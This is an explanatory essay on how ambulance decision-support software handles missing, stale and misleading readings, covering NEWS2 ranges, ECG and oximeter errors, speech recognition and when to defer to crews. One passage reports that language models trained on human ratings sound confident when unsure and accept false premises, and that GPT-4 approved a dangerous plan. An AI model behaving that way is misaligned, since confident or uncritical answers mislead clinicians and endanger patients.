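Ambulance crews cannot establish some facts at the scene, even with better equipment. Proctor, Lyttle and colleagues (2024), in *Which elements of hospital-based clinical decision support tools*, reviewed 25 hospital tools for children with head injuries to see what paramedics could use, and concluded that none could move directly into ambulance work. Most of the tools help a doctor decide whether a child needs a CT scan, whereas a crew has to decide whether the child can stay at home. Some of the criteria are also hard to assess at the scene. Eight tools include amnesia, which nobody can assess in a child who does not yet talk, and twelve include headache, which a toddler may show only by crying. Hospital staff can watch a child for hours to see whether vomiting continues, but a crew often cannot wait.

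Crews may also lack the training to collect the data. Fifteen of the tools use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is hard to score in a young child. Proctor and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of the paramedics felt "not at all confident" doing a neurological assessment of a child with a head injury. PECARN, the most widely validated tool, avoids part of the problem by starting with the child's age. For children under two, it omits the question about headache and includes one about whether the parents think the child is behaving normally. Designers who know in advance that crews won't be able to get an answer can often substitute a question that the people on scene can answer.

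### Why absence carries information

Crews decide what to measure, so a missing measurement partly reflects what they saw. The Danish crews, for example, take a temperature when they suspect an infection, and they prioritise urgent treatment over recording measurements. A missing temperature may mean that the patient had no sign of infection or that the crew was too busy giving urgent treatment.

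Two studies link gaps in ambulance records to a higher risk of death. *Lack of Emergency Medical Services Documentation Is Associated with Poor Patient Outcomes* (2010) covered 4,744 injured patients. In 28% of cases, the ambulance record lacked basic measurements from the scene. After adjustment for differences between cases, these patients had about twice the odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.10). The study treats the gap as a lapse in care and proposes that services use it to pick out cases for review. But the crew may have been too busy trying to stop a haemorrhage to record the measurements, in which case the severity of the injury would explain both the gap and the death. The adjustment can't fully rule this out, because the record lacks the measurements that would show how ill the patient was at the scene.

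Sørensen, Søvsø and colleagues (2023), in *Critically deviating vital signs among patients with non-specific diagnoses*, studied 41,539 Danish ambulance patients who received only a general diagnosis in hospital, such as unexplained chest pain. The first set of vital signs was incomplete for 16% of them. Compared with patients whose readings were all normal, and after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses, this group had 14.7 times the odds of dying within 30 days (95% confidence interval 9 to 24). That ratio was higher than the 6.1 for patients with abnormal but non-critical readings, though lower than the 47.6 for those with critical ones. The ratios are large partly because very few patients with normal readings died, and the findings may not apply to patients with a clear diagnosis.

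Missing measurements can also be a sign that a patient's problem is less serious. *The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study*, which used records from Yorkshire to predict which hospital visits were avoidable, found that temperature was missing for 11.0% of patients with an avoidable visit and 6.3% of the others. Its figures also show that the visit was avoidable for 10.9% of patients with no score on NEWS2, a British warning score, slightly more than the 9.5% of patients with a score of 0, which means that every vital sign is normal. *Prehospital vital sign monitoring in paediatric patients* found that crews were less likely to record a full set of vital signs for children they considered non-urgent. The youngest children also had more gaps, presumably because their vital signs are hard to measure.

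These findings are compatible, because crews skip measurements both when a patient looks well and when there is no time. Patients with missing measurements therefore include some of the healthiest and some of the sickest, in proportions that depend on the service and the kind of call.

Statisticians call the hardest version of this problem data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on record. For example, a finger probe needs pulsing blood to work, so it fails most often in patients whose circulation is collapsing, and the readings it does produce come disproportionately from healthier people. Collecting more of those readings will not show what the missing ones would have been. Other gaps are easier to handle. A battery failure is unrelated to whether the lost reading would have been high or low,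 so the remaining readings are still a fair sample. If gaps are more common in toddlers, an analysis can allow for that using each patient's recorded age.

### Ways of filling a gap

The simplest method is to assume that a missing value is normal, as Lindskou and colleagues did for the first score of each patient. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* describes a hospital program that counted patients as alert if they had no coma score. *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score* had no data on who was receiving oxygen, so every patient got 0 points for an item worth 2. The paper calls the result an incomplete version of the score.

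Most patients have normal readings, so treating a missing reading as normal is usually correct. When it is wrong, it can make the total score too low but never too high, because each item adds zero points or more. About four in five of the first Danish scores lacked a temperature reading. These scores also predicted deaths better among patients with more complete readings, although those patients may differ from the rest in other ways.

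The next option is to carry the last value forward, as both the hospital program and the later Danish scores did. This works for facts that don't change during a call, such as age or allergies. But in the first ten minutes, a typical Danish record contained four pulse readings and only one breathing rate and one coma score. A program that recalculates the total with each new pulse reading reuses the old coma score, so the total looks current even if the patient has since lost consciousness.

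To prevent this, each type of value needs a time limit, and some events should make a value expire immediately. A blood pressure reading should expire when the crew gives a nitrate, and an oxygen saturation reading when the crew changes the oxygen flow. The intervals that services already set for repeating measurements, such as every five minutes for an unstable patient in Arizona, are a sensible starting point for the time limits. The software can still show an expired value with its age, but should treat it as missing in any calculation.

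Software can also estimate the missing value from the others. Researchers often use multiple imputation, in which a program fills each gap several times with plausible values, analyses every completed copy of the data and combines the results. *Predicting in-hospital mortality among non-trauma patients based on vital sign changes* used this method when around half of the breathing rates and 30% of the temperatures were missing. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, a trial of software for ambulance control rooms, between 11% and 14% of ambulance readings were missing. The researchers first filled gaps with readings from the patient's hospital visit within the next 24 hours, which left under 5% missing, and imputed the rest.

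An ambulance crew doesn't have the readings a hospital will take later. Standard imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates, also assumes that patients with a missing value resemble patients who have that value and match them on everything else recorded. This assumption is false when data are missing not at random. And a method that estimates the average well over thousands of patients can mislead about one of them. For example, if a patient's oxygen saturation is either 97% or 85%, an estimate of 91% is wrong in both cases.

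Cruder estimates may be more useful on scene. *A retrospective quality assessment of pre-hospital emergency medical documentation* found that when Norwegian ambulance records lacked exact numbers, researchers could often work out the broad category of a patient's consciousness, breathing or blood pressure from the crew's written description. Such a description may be enough to show that a value is not in the dangerous range, but it cannot replace the number when a drug dose depends on it.

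Some of the 16 studies reviewed by Naylor, Dicker and colleagues (2025) in *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality* excluded patients with missing readings. Their published accuracy was therefore measured only on patients with complete readings, but software on a call cannot exclude the others. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, which also excluded patients with missing readings, warns that excluding these patients, imputing the missing readings or assuming they are normal can all bias the results.

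### Models trained with gaps

A model can learn from missing values if its training data contain them. *Outcomes after helicopter versus ground emergency medical services for major trauma* sorted each vital sign into bands and made "missing" a separate band. This method uses the fact that a reading is missing, but treats all readings within a band as equal.

The SINEPOST researchers first considered whether a blank could mean "no". Yorkshire crews record the insertion of a tube into a vein only if they have done it, so a blank reasonably means that they haven't. The researchers then dropped every item that was missing from more than 30% of records, because crews may not complete it reliably and the model could fail in practice. The pain score, missing from 28%, fell just within this limit. The researchers do not specify how the model handles the remaining gaps. Its algorithm, XGBoost, builds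 a large set of decision trees and can learn which branch to follow when a value is blank. If the model uses this feature, missing readings could push its estimate towards "avoidable", because they were more common in patients with avoidable visits. That would be unsafe for a patient whose readings are missing because the crew has been too busy to take them.

It is reasonable to drop an item that crews seldom record, but the right items to drop vary from place to place. Temperature was missing from 7% of the Yorkshire records and from 58% of the northern Danish ones, even when readings from any point in the mission were counted. The pattern can also change over time within one service. *The data quality and applicability of a Danish prehospital electronic health record* reports that the share of patients without a coma score rose from 5% in 2019 to 11.2% in 2020. If a model had been trained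 on the 2019 records, coma scores would have been missing about twice as often when it was used a year later, and a missing score might not have meant the same thing. Introducing the software could also change the pattern, since crews will fill in more fields if a screen prompts them to.

### "Unknown" and the missing third answer

Showing "unknown" avoids inventing a value, but the crew still has to decide what to do next. In KIRETT, the question beside the value typically allows only two answers. Nadeem and colleagues write that "yes" and "no" are the only logical answers to a question such as "Does the patient have fever?"

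A patient either has a fever or doesn't, but the crew may not know which. If the software has no "can't tell" button, they have to guess, jump to another part of the decision graph or put the device aside. A guess does more damage than a blank because the software stores it as a finding, and later steps may rely on it.

One of KIRETT's questions with several answers allows for doubt, but in the same option as a normal finding. The question covers what the crew heard through the stethoscope, and the option is "Inconspicuous / Not clear". A paramedic who heard healthy lungs and one who heard nothing over a running engine would both choose it, so an unclear finding is in effect recorded as normal.

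The path also needs a next step for a third answer, such as "unknown", and the right step depends on the question. If the crew can't tell whether a patient with low blood sugar is able to swallow, the path should continue as if the answer were "no", because glucose by mouth could choke the patient. If they can't find out whether a breathless patient has taken sildenafil, a cautious protocol might call for withholding the nitrate and referring the question to a physician. If they haven't yet taken a temperature, the path can often continue and return to the question later. These are medical decisions, so the medical director should make them when approving the path. Separate buttons for "not yet" and "not possible" would help, since the software should repeat the question after the first and stop asking after the second.

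Asking the crew is often the best way to get missing data, but it takes their attention, and insisting on an answer can lead them to enter an unreliable one. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* used data from two hospital systems. The first let staff save an incomplete set of vital signs and the second discouraged it, and only the first had missing values. Staff using the second may have measured more, or they may have entered a customary number to complete the form. The study that gave every patient 0 points for oxygen also noted that its recorded breathing rates hardly varied, which is what would happen if staff wrote down a usual figure instead of counting.

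### When a missing value matters

Software can work out whether a missing value could make any difference, so it does not need to fill every gap or ask about it. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), published by the Royal College of Physicians in London, illustrates this. It assigns 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with more points for more abnormal readings. Receiving oxygen adds 2 points, for a maximum of 20. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency response.

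Suppose a crew has taken most of a patient's readings but not the oxygen saturation or the temperature.

| Item | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 20 per minute | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Air or oxygen | Room air | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | Missing | 0 to 3 |
| Temperature | Missing | 0 to 3 |
| **Total** | | **3 to 9** |

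If the software assumes that the missing values are normal, it reports a low score of 3. The true score could be anything from 3 to 9, a range that includes both thresholds. An accurate display would therefore show "3 to 9" and prompt the crew for a reading.

The software should ask for the saturation first, because the probe takes seconds and a result of 93% or less would bring the total to at least 5 whatever the temperature. If the saturation is 98%, the total must be between 3 and 6. The crew then needs the thermometer as well, because a high fever adds 2 points and could bring the total to 5. If the saturation is 90%, the total must be between 6 and 9, so the urgent review is certain and the crew needs the temperature only to decide whether to treat the case as an emergency.

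Another patient might have the same two gaps but 8 points from the other readings. The total would be between 8 and 14, which is above 7 whatever the missing values are. The software should report a high score at once, since withholding the result until someone enters a temperature would only cause delay.

When items of a score are missing, the software should calculate the range of possible totals. The lowest is the sum of the known points, and the highest adds the most points each missing item could contribute. If the protocol requires the same action across that range, the software should propose it immediately. Otherwise, it should ask for whichever missing value could change the action. Software that assumes missing values are normal presents the lowest possible total as the patient's score.

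The test has to apply to the action because the total score does not always determine the action. Under the Royal College's guidance, 3 points on any single item also call for an urgent review. A patient with 1 known point and no temperature reading can't reach 5, but a temperature of 35.0 °C or below would add 3 points and trigger the review anyway. A missing reading may also matter for only some of the decisions about a patient. The patient with 8 known points needs an emergency response whatever his oxygen saturation is, but the crew still needs the reading to decide how much oxygen to give.

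The procedure also applies beyond scores. According to Proctor and colleagues, most British ambulance services have a local policy of taking every child under two with a head injury to hospital, however minor the injury seems. For a child of 14 months, software should therefore not delay that decision to ask about vomiting.

Stale values are handled the same way. If the first patient's pulse reading has expired, its 2 points become 0 to 3, and the possible total widens from 3–9 to 1–10. Even a current reading can leave a range of possible points if the patient's history is incomplete. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients with a chronic form of respiratory failure, which gives 0 points instead of 3 for a saturation of 90% on room air. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system* notes that emergency departments often lack this part of the history at triage, and an ambulance crew is unlikely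 to have it more often.

The main drawback is that the range includes every possible value, however unlikely. Before the crew has measured anything, it runs from 0 to 20, and a program that applied the rule mechanically would prompt the crew about everything. Once most of the readings are in, the prompts should be far less frequent. In the first ten minutes of the Danish records, the median score, counting only known points, was 1, so in at least half of those cases a missing temperature alone could not have raised the total to 5. Software could reduce the prompts further by ignoring very unlikely values, such as severe hypothermia in a warm room, but it would need an estimate of how common those values are among patients missing that reading, and data from patients who had the reading cannot reliably provide one.

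## Data the software has but cannot interpret

The range of possible NEWS2 totals is reliable only if the readings behind it are accurate. The patient with 3 known points and no oxygen saturation or temperature could have a total anywhere from 3 to 9, so the software keeps prompting the crew for the missing readings. If the probe then shows 98% and the thermometer a normal temperature, the total becomes 3 and the prompts stop. But if the patient has spent the evening beside a faulty gas boiler, the prompts have stopped because of a wrong value, since carbon monoxide makes a pulse oximeter read too high.

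A wrong value that looks alarming is usually less dangerous than one that looks normal, because it gives the crew a reason to check the patient. If a cold finger gives an oxygen saturation reading of 79%, the crew will probably look at the patient, see that he is pink and talking, and move the probe.

### Corrupted signals: the ambulance ECG

A crew normally records a 12-lead ECG by sticking ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest. A program in the device then measures the trace and prints an interpretation. The most urgent finding is a STEMI, a heart attack in which a blocked artery usually raises a part of the trace called the ST segment. A crew that recognises one can take the patient straight to a hospital that can reopen the artery.

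*Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a test of one such program on 200 ambulance ECGs, half of which showed a STEMI. The program recognised 58 of the 100 STEMIs and gave no false alarms on the other 100 ECGs. Because only 100 ECGs had no STEMI, the true false-alarm rate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 96% to 100%. Among 1,000 patients with chest pain, 50 of whom had a STEMI, the program would find 29 of the STEMIs and miss 21. If its specificity were 96%, it would also raise 38 false alarms, more than the number of STEMIs it found.

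When the program missed a STEMI, its most common printouts were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". The first is an abstention, although the test counted it as a miss. A paramedic who reads it can press the electrodes down, ask the patient to lie still and record again, which takes perhaps a minute. But if the ECG device passes its result to guidance software as a yes or no, the abstention becomes "no STEMI". Software that receives ECG results therefore needs a separate code for "could not read".

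Shivering, movement and loose electrodes commonly add spikes and drift to ECGs recorded on scene, which can hide a raised ST segment or imitate one. In a French pilot study, *Assessment of the Technical Interpretability of Prehospital ECGs*, 102 of 118 ambulance ECGs were free of interference, but only 87 met all the technical criteria. The pass rate was 73.7% for teams both with and without a physician, though only 19 traces came from teams without one. These figures come from a secondary analysis that left out one criterion and excluded traces with a STEMI or a conduction abnormality. The pass rate was lower in the main analysis. At least 15 of the 31 traces that failed had no interference, so they must have failed for some other reason. Compliance was lower on the chest-lead criteria, and 11 traces did not identify the patient. A program that checks only for noise would accept a clean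 trace recorded with a misplaced electrode or one that belongs to another patient.

Equipment that is easier to use may prevent some of these errors. *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction* describes a small ECG device paired with an algorithm for detecting STEMI. The device has a single-piece disposable electrode, so the crew does not have to place ten separate ones.

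The 58% sensitivity applies to one program, not to automatic readers in general. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of readings by crews, remote clinicians and algorithms. Sensitivity for STEMI was high, but specificity varied with the reader. A positive reading was more likely to be correct when it came from a remote specialist than from the crew alone. Newer automatic readers, including neural networks, learn patterns from large numbers of labelled traces. Miles and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85–90% for such algorithms, but this is for acute coronary syndrome, which is broader and harder to detect than STEMI. The figure therefore cannot be used to measure how much better they are than the older program. Studies may also overstate any reader's accuracy if the researchers first removed unreadable traces.

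### Clean signals that mislead: the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two wavelengths differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, and the device estimates oxygen saturation from the difference. Because it uses only two wavelengths, it cannot identify haemoglobin that is carrying something else.

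*Pulse Oximetry* explains that a pulse oximeter reads haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide much as it reads haemoglobin bound to oxygen. The reading can therefore appear normal while the patient is dangerously short of oxygen. Methaemoglobin, a form that certain drugs and chemicals produce, pulls the reading towards 85% whatever the true saturation. Both errors can occur with a well-fitted probe and a perfect pulse waveform. Detecting them takes a co-oximeter, which uses more wavelengths, and few crews carry the equipment to analyse a blood sample. Crews are more likely to notice signs of carbon monoxide exposure at the scene, such as everyone in the flat having a headache.

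Poor circulation can leave the oximeter with no reading or make it show a wrong one. When a reading does not fit the patient, the same paper recommends checking the probe's contact and position first, then the circulation and waveform.

Oximeters also read slightly too high on darker skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip models from a home-monitoring scheme in England. At the same true saturation, they read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on a median dark skin tone than on a median light one. Experiments on pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* suggest that pigment weakens the change in red-light absorption that a fall in oxygen should produce, so the device registers less of the fall.

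A difference of 1.5 points can more than double the chance of missing a patient near a treatment threshold. Suppose the protocol calls for oxygen when the reading is below 92%, and a patient's true saturation is 90%. If the device's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, it will read 92% or higher about 16% of the time. With an upward bias of 1.5 points, it will do so about 40% of the time.

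Hospital data show the same pattern. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of patients whose oximeters read 92–96%. The true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* puts the relative risk of hidden low oxygen at 2.1. It attributes the extra risk to small differences between the groups in the average error (under 2.5%) and the spread of errors (under 5%). The paper proposes light sources that each emit a single wavelength, which would reduce the error for everyone.

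Software cannot correct the problem by subtracting a constant, because the overestimate grows as oxygen falls and individual errors vary. It could instead treat a reading as a range. If the true saturation behind a displayed 94% could be anywhere from 91% to 96%, the patient with 3 known points would have a saturation score between 0 and 3 and a total between 3 and 6, which again includes the threshold of 5. This approach would produce more prompts, and the width of the range has to be based on tests on patients like the ones crews see.

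*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* reported in February 2025 that pulse oximeter guidance from the FDA, the American regulator, and ISO, the international standards body, was under re-evaluation because of findings on skin colour. The required tests used healthy volunteers with steady oxygen saturations of roughly 70–100% and graded their skin on the visual Fitzpatrick scale, which the Open Oximetry Project wants to replace. The tests provided no data on patients with low blood pressure or poor circulation in the limbs, who are among those for whom an ambulance crew most needs a reading.

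### Patients unlike the training data

A model can also misinterpret accurate readings when the patient differs from everyone in its training data. Its confidence may then stay high or even rise.

A simple model trained on data from adults might estimate the risk of serious illness from the pulse. It computes z = 0.05 × (pulse − 110) and converts the result into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). At a pulse of 110, the risk is 50%. At 150, z is 2 and the risk is 88%. If a crew uses the model on a three-month-old baby, for whom a pulse of 150 is normal, it still returns 88%. A probability far from 50% means that the input is far from the model's dividing line, but does not indicate whether the training data included similar patients.

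Models that choose among several conditions have the same weakness. They usually score each condition and scale the scores so that the probabilities add up to 100%. If a patient's condition is not on the list, the model still divides the full 100% among the wrong answers. KIRETT's estimate of the type of emergency has the same limit, since its model can pick only from the situations the designers included.

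An out-of-distribution check compares a new patient with the training data and flags the patient if the difference is too large. One method measures the distance to the most similar training patients. Another trains several models on different samples of the data and looks for disagreement between them. Either could flag the baby if someone has entered the age or weight. The program could do the same more simply by enforcing an age limit stated in its instructions for use.

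Neither method would reliably catch the man beside the boiler. His pulse of 112, systolic pressure of 105 and saturation of 98% are an ordinary combination, and the data do not include the fact that sets him apart. Both methods have the same limitation when applied to the SINEPOST model, which was trained only on patients who went to hospital. Someone who would normally stay at home can have the same vital signs as many patients in the training set but a different risk. Several models trained on the same incomplete records may also all make the same mistake.

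Out-of-distribution checks also raise false alarms. Very sick patients are rare, so their readings are unusual, and a check that flags anything unusual will flag many of these patients. If the software then gives no answer, the crew loses its help when they most want it.

The speech-recognition program RescueSpeech is an example of a model tested on unfamiliar data. Its developers adapted it to German rescue conversations using about 1.6 hours of clean recordings. In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (2025), Moser, Stanic and Sariyar compared it with five other systems on simulated emergency dialogues. It made about 52 more errors per 100 words than the best system, a Swiss commercial product called recapp that was trained on thousands of hours of speech. Moser and colleagues mainly blame RescueSpeech's small, uniform training set, though its design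 is also older. The test voices were synthesised, which probably made them even less like its training recordings. RescueSpeech kept producing text throughout the test, and a buyer could not have foreseen the problem from its specialised name.

### Speech and ambiguous findings

Speech recognition would free a crew from typing, but the noise in an ambulance makes speech harder to recognise. Moser and colleagues mixed 99 dialogues with four kinds of background noise at five levels. Accuracy was fairly stable until the speech was only about 3 decibels louder than the noise, or about twice as powerful. When the noise was 2 decibels louder than the speech, the systems made about 20 more errors per 100 words than in the quietest condition. Noise from an ambulance interior, including the engine and siren, reduced accuracy less than noise from a crowded indoor space such as a railway station. In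 the crowded-space noise, the systems transcribed "intravenous" as "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" as "oxygen mass".

Some common accuracy measures barely reflect such errors. At the worst noise level, a score for similarity of meaning, with a maximum of 1, fell by only 0.04. A long transcript can keep its general meaning even when one wrong word changes how the crew should give a drug.

Speech recognition is harder when several people talk at once. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial engines on 40 recordings of simulated calls to sick children. Each call involved four to six ambulance staff and a distraught parent who interrupted them. The researchers scored each engine with F1, which combines the share of the correct words that the engine captured with the share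 of its output that was correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Information | Best F1 score | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 0.91 | Google |
| Blood glucose | 0.81 | Google |
| Blood pressure | 0.60 | Google |
| Medication | 0.58 | Google |
| Pupils | 0.54 | Azure |
| Airway | 0.52 | OpenAI |

The engines date from April 2023, and newer ones should do better. Their errors are still instructive because many produced plausible medical language, which is harder to spot as a mistake than a nonsense word. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) became "hypotension" (low), and "hypoglycemia" became "hyperglycemia". One engine replaced clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, with Klonopin, a brand of sedative.

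More recent systems have reduced these errors but not removed them. In the preprint *Clinical Concept-Based Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Model Pipelines*, which has not yet passed peer review, Cai, Holmes and Bowen (2026) tested systems for trauma care in New Zealand. The best speech engine, AssemblyAI, got about 13 words in 100 wrong, and every engine made clinically important errors. Cleaning the transcripts afterwards with the language model GPT-5.5 raised the F1 score for clinical terms by up to 0.13. Cai and colleagues intend the system for documents that a clinician reviews.

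Luo and colleagues suggest that a language model could correct "hypertensive" to "hypotensive" when the blood pressure in the same sentence is low. This would often be right, but the engine may have transcribed the number incorrectly. The model would then change a correct word to match a wrong number, removing the contradiction that was the only sign of the error. The software should show the crew both versions before anyone treats the patient based on that sentence.

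A crew can also report exactly what it found and still be unable to interpret it. In the English rendering of KIRETT's menu, "Inconspicuous / Not clear" is a single answer, so the patient follows the same branch whether the paramedic heard healthy lungs or couldn't hear them over a generator. In a very severe asthma attack, so little air moves that the wheeze disappears, and near-silence may be the most dangerous finding.

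This error is harder to repair than a bad sensor reading. The paramedic has already judged the quality of the signal, but the menu does not record that judgement. No later check can recover it, because the stored answer is the same in both cases. With separate answers, the software would continue along the path if the lungs were healthy, and ask for another attempt away from the generator if the result was unclear. "Almost no sound despite good listening conditions" should be a separate answer that leads to urgent care.

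### Language models that answer anyway

Language models can interpret messy reports. Goldbaum (2026) describes research at the University at Buffalo in which a model read ambulance calls about injured children and made triage decisions about as accurately as staff, even though more than 98% of the words were not medical. It is harder for an assistant to recognise when a report does not contain the answer.

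Examinations do not measure whether software can interpret the data it has. Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (*Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, 2025) collected 24,300 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for the American ambulance certification exam. They tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the subject of the question, the certification level and relevant reference texts improved accuracy by up to 4.59% over standard retrieval methods. With these additions, models with 32 billion parameters passed every simulated exam.

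The questions average about 19 tokens (words or parts of words), so most are a sentence long. The model must choose from a list of options that always includes the correct answer. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, while declining to answer scores nothing. Ge and colleagues also gave the models access to four million real ambulance records, but first deleted every field marked "Not Recorded" or "Unknown" and dropped any record that lost more than 30% of its fields this way. This makes the records easier to search, but it also removes the examples that would show a model how often crews have to work with information missing.

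High scores elsewhere have the same limit, because the writer of a standard vignette has already decided which facts matter and supplied them. *Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment* (2026) reports accuracy of 100% for ChatGPT-4o, 92% for Claude 3.5, 86% for Gemini 2.0 and 70% for DeepSeek R1 on questions about resuscitation. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) presented five standard emergencies to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times each. Both models identified every emergency and its urgency correctly. On first-aid advice, Claude scored 2.0 out of 2 and GPT-4o scored 1.5, partly because GPT-4o left things out. Newer models have replaced all of these and probably score higher, but their scores on standard vignettes would have the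 same limit.

Software can also recognise a condition correctly but give the wrong advice about it. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies* (2025) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT identified 94% of children's emergencies but gave correct first-aid instructions in only 45% of cases. It recommended incorrect advanced life support techniques in 13.6%. The answers all sounded plausible, so a reader could not have told the good ones from the bad by their tone.

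Part of the reason is how developers train these models. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) point out in *Black Box Warning* that people rate the answers during training and tend to prefer helpful, confident ones. That can teach a model to sound sure when it should express doubt. The models they discuss also tended to accept false statements in a question instead of challenging them. In one test they cite, ChatGPT did not object when asked for antibiotic tablets to send home with a patient who was in severe respiratory failure and about to need a breathing tube.

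The problem becomes more dangerous when the assistant receives speech. Suppose a paramedic says "hypoglycemia" and the speech engine writes "hyperglycemia". The language model receives only the text and gives a fluent, accurate account of how to treat high blood sugar. Both programs have performed reasonably well by their own measures, but the patient does not get the glucose they need. A meter reading of 48 mg/dL would expose the mistake if the software compared it with the transcript.

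### Checks before the software uses a value

Several checks can catch such errors, and they work best in a fixed order, because each relies on those before it.

The first step is a signal-quality check, which examines the raw signal for flat stretches, sudden jumps, missing pulses or excessive noise before anything computes a number from it. For speech, the equivalent is the ratio of voice to background noise. The results from Moser and colleagues suggest that when this ratio is below about 3 decibels, the software should at least read drug names and routes back for confirmation. Guidance software often receives only the finished number, however, so it cannot run this check. In that case the monitor has to send a quality rating with the number.

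A plausibility range rejects values that cannot be right, such as an oxygen saturation of 104% or a systolic pressure below the diastolic. It must be wide enough to include readings from patients who are close to death. KIRETT stores a minimum and maximum for some values, but these mark where the value should ideally lie. Nadeem and colleagues describe no separate check for readings that are probably false, though the monitor may run its own. A program that has only the ideal range treats every false reading outside it as a sign of illness.

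The software can then compare independent sensors. If the ECG shows a heart rate of 118 and the finger probe counts a pulse of 62, the probe is missing beats and its saturation reading is suspect. This check works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. A second pulse oximeter would repeat the first one's error on the man beside the boiler, but a carbon monoxide alarm would not. The same applies to language models. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check a treatment plan by GPT-3.5 that contained two dangerous errors, and GPT-4 approved it. Sensors can also disagree when both are working. In some irregular heart rhythms, weak beats appear on the ECG but never reach the finger, so the crew should feel the pulse before anyone discards a reading.

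A trend check compares the new value with earlier ones. If saturation goes from 97% to 79% and back within three seconds, artefact is much more likely than illness. But a heart can stop without a warning trend, so the software should respond to a sudden change by prompting the crew to check the patient immediately, and should never silently delete the reading. A trend check cannot detect a constant error. On darker skin, the trend may also be too flat, because the oximeter registers only part of the fall in oxygen.

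If doubt remains, the software should withhold any conclusion that depends on the suspect value and state the reason, such as "finger probe and ECG disagree". It should record the abstention as a separate kind of result, so that no later step mistakes it for a normal finding. Without a carbon monoxide sensor, none of the automatic checks would have helped the man beside the boiler. In his case, a crew member would have to smell fumes or hear about the family's headaches, and the software would have to let them mark the saturation reading as unreliable.

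### Choosing how strict to be

Every check needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold suppresses more good readings as well as more bad ones. Suppose a monitor produces 1,000 readings, of which 100 are wrong. The figures below are invented, but any check that measures quality imperfectly produces a similar pattern.

| Setting | Bad readings passed | Good readings suppressed | Share of displayed readings that are wrong |
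|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 5.4% |
| Strict | 10 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 1.4% |

The strict setting stops 40 more bad readings but loses 162 more good ones. It is worth using if letting a bad reading through does more than about four times as much harm as suppressing a good one. The relative harm depends on the instrument. Losing a saturation reading does little harm because the crew can repeat it in seconds. But losing a readable ECG of a heart attack can delay the patient's arrival at the right hospital, and the printouts about data quality on missed STEMIs show that this harm is real.

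A strict check is also unlikely to suppress good readings at random. A weak pulse looks like a poor signal, so the check will reject more good readings from patients in shock than from healthy ones. A service that examines only the overall error rate could choose a setting that works well for most patients but leaves the screen blank for the sickest.

A designer can set different signal-quality thresholds for different uses of a reading. The software can show the crew a doubtful reading, clearly marked, because they can compare it with the patient. It can require a better signal before adding the reading to a score, and a still better one before choosing a treatment step, much as the Paris defibrillator waits for a clean signal before it offers a shock.

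## Deciding when to hand over

The software should defer to the crew when the expected harm of its own best action is greater than the expected harm of the crew's decision plus the harm of the delay caused by handing over. A designer calculates expected harm by multiplying the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and adding up the results. This comparison is needed even when the readings are good, because either the software or the crew can still be wrong.

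The rule comes from the "reject option" for pattern-recognition programs, which Chow (1970) analysed mathematically in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow assigned one penalty to each mistake and another to each refusal to answer. The program should refuse when the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds the penalty for refusing. When the software hands a case to an ambulance crew, the penalty for refusing can't be a single number, because the crew also makes mistakes.

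### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The software estimates the probability p that a patient needs a certain drug. A needless dose does 1 unit of harm and a missed dose does 5.

If the software proposes the drug, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is 1 − p. If it proposes withholding the drug, the expected harm is 5p. The two are equal when p is 1/6, or about 0.17, so withholding the drug is the better proposal below that value and giving it is better above.

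The crew recognises 90% of the patients who need the drug and correctly withholds it from 85% of those who don't. Its missed doses add 5 × 0.10 × p, or 0.50p, and its needless doses add 0.15 × (1 − p), for a total of 0.15 + 0.35p. If we add 0.05 for the time and attention that asking takes, the total is 0.20 + 0.35p.

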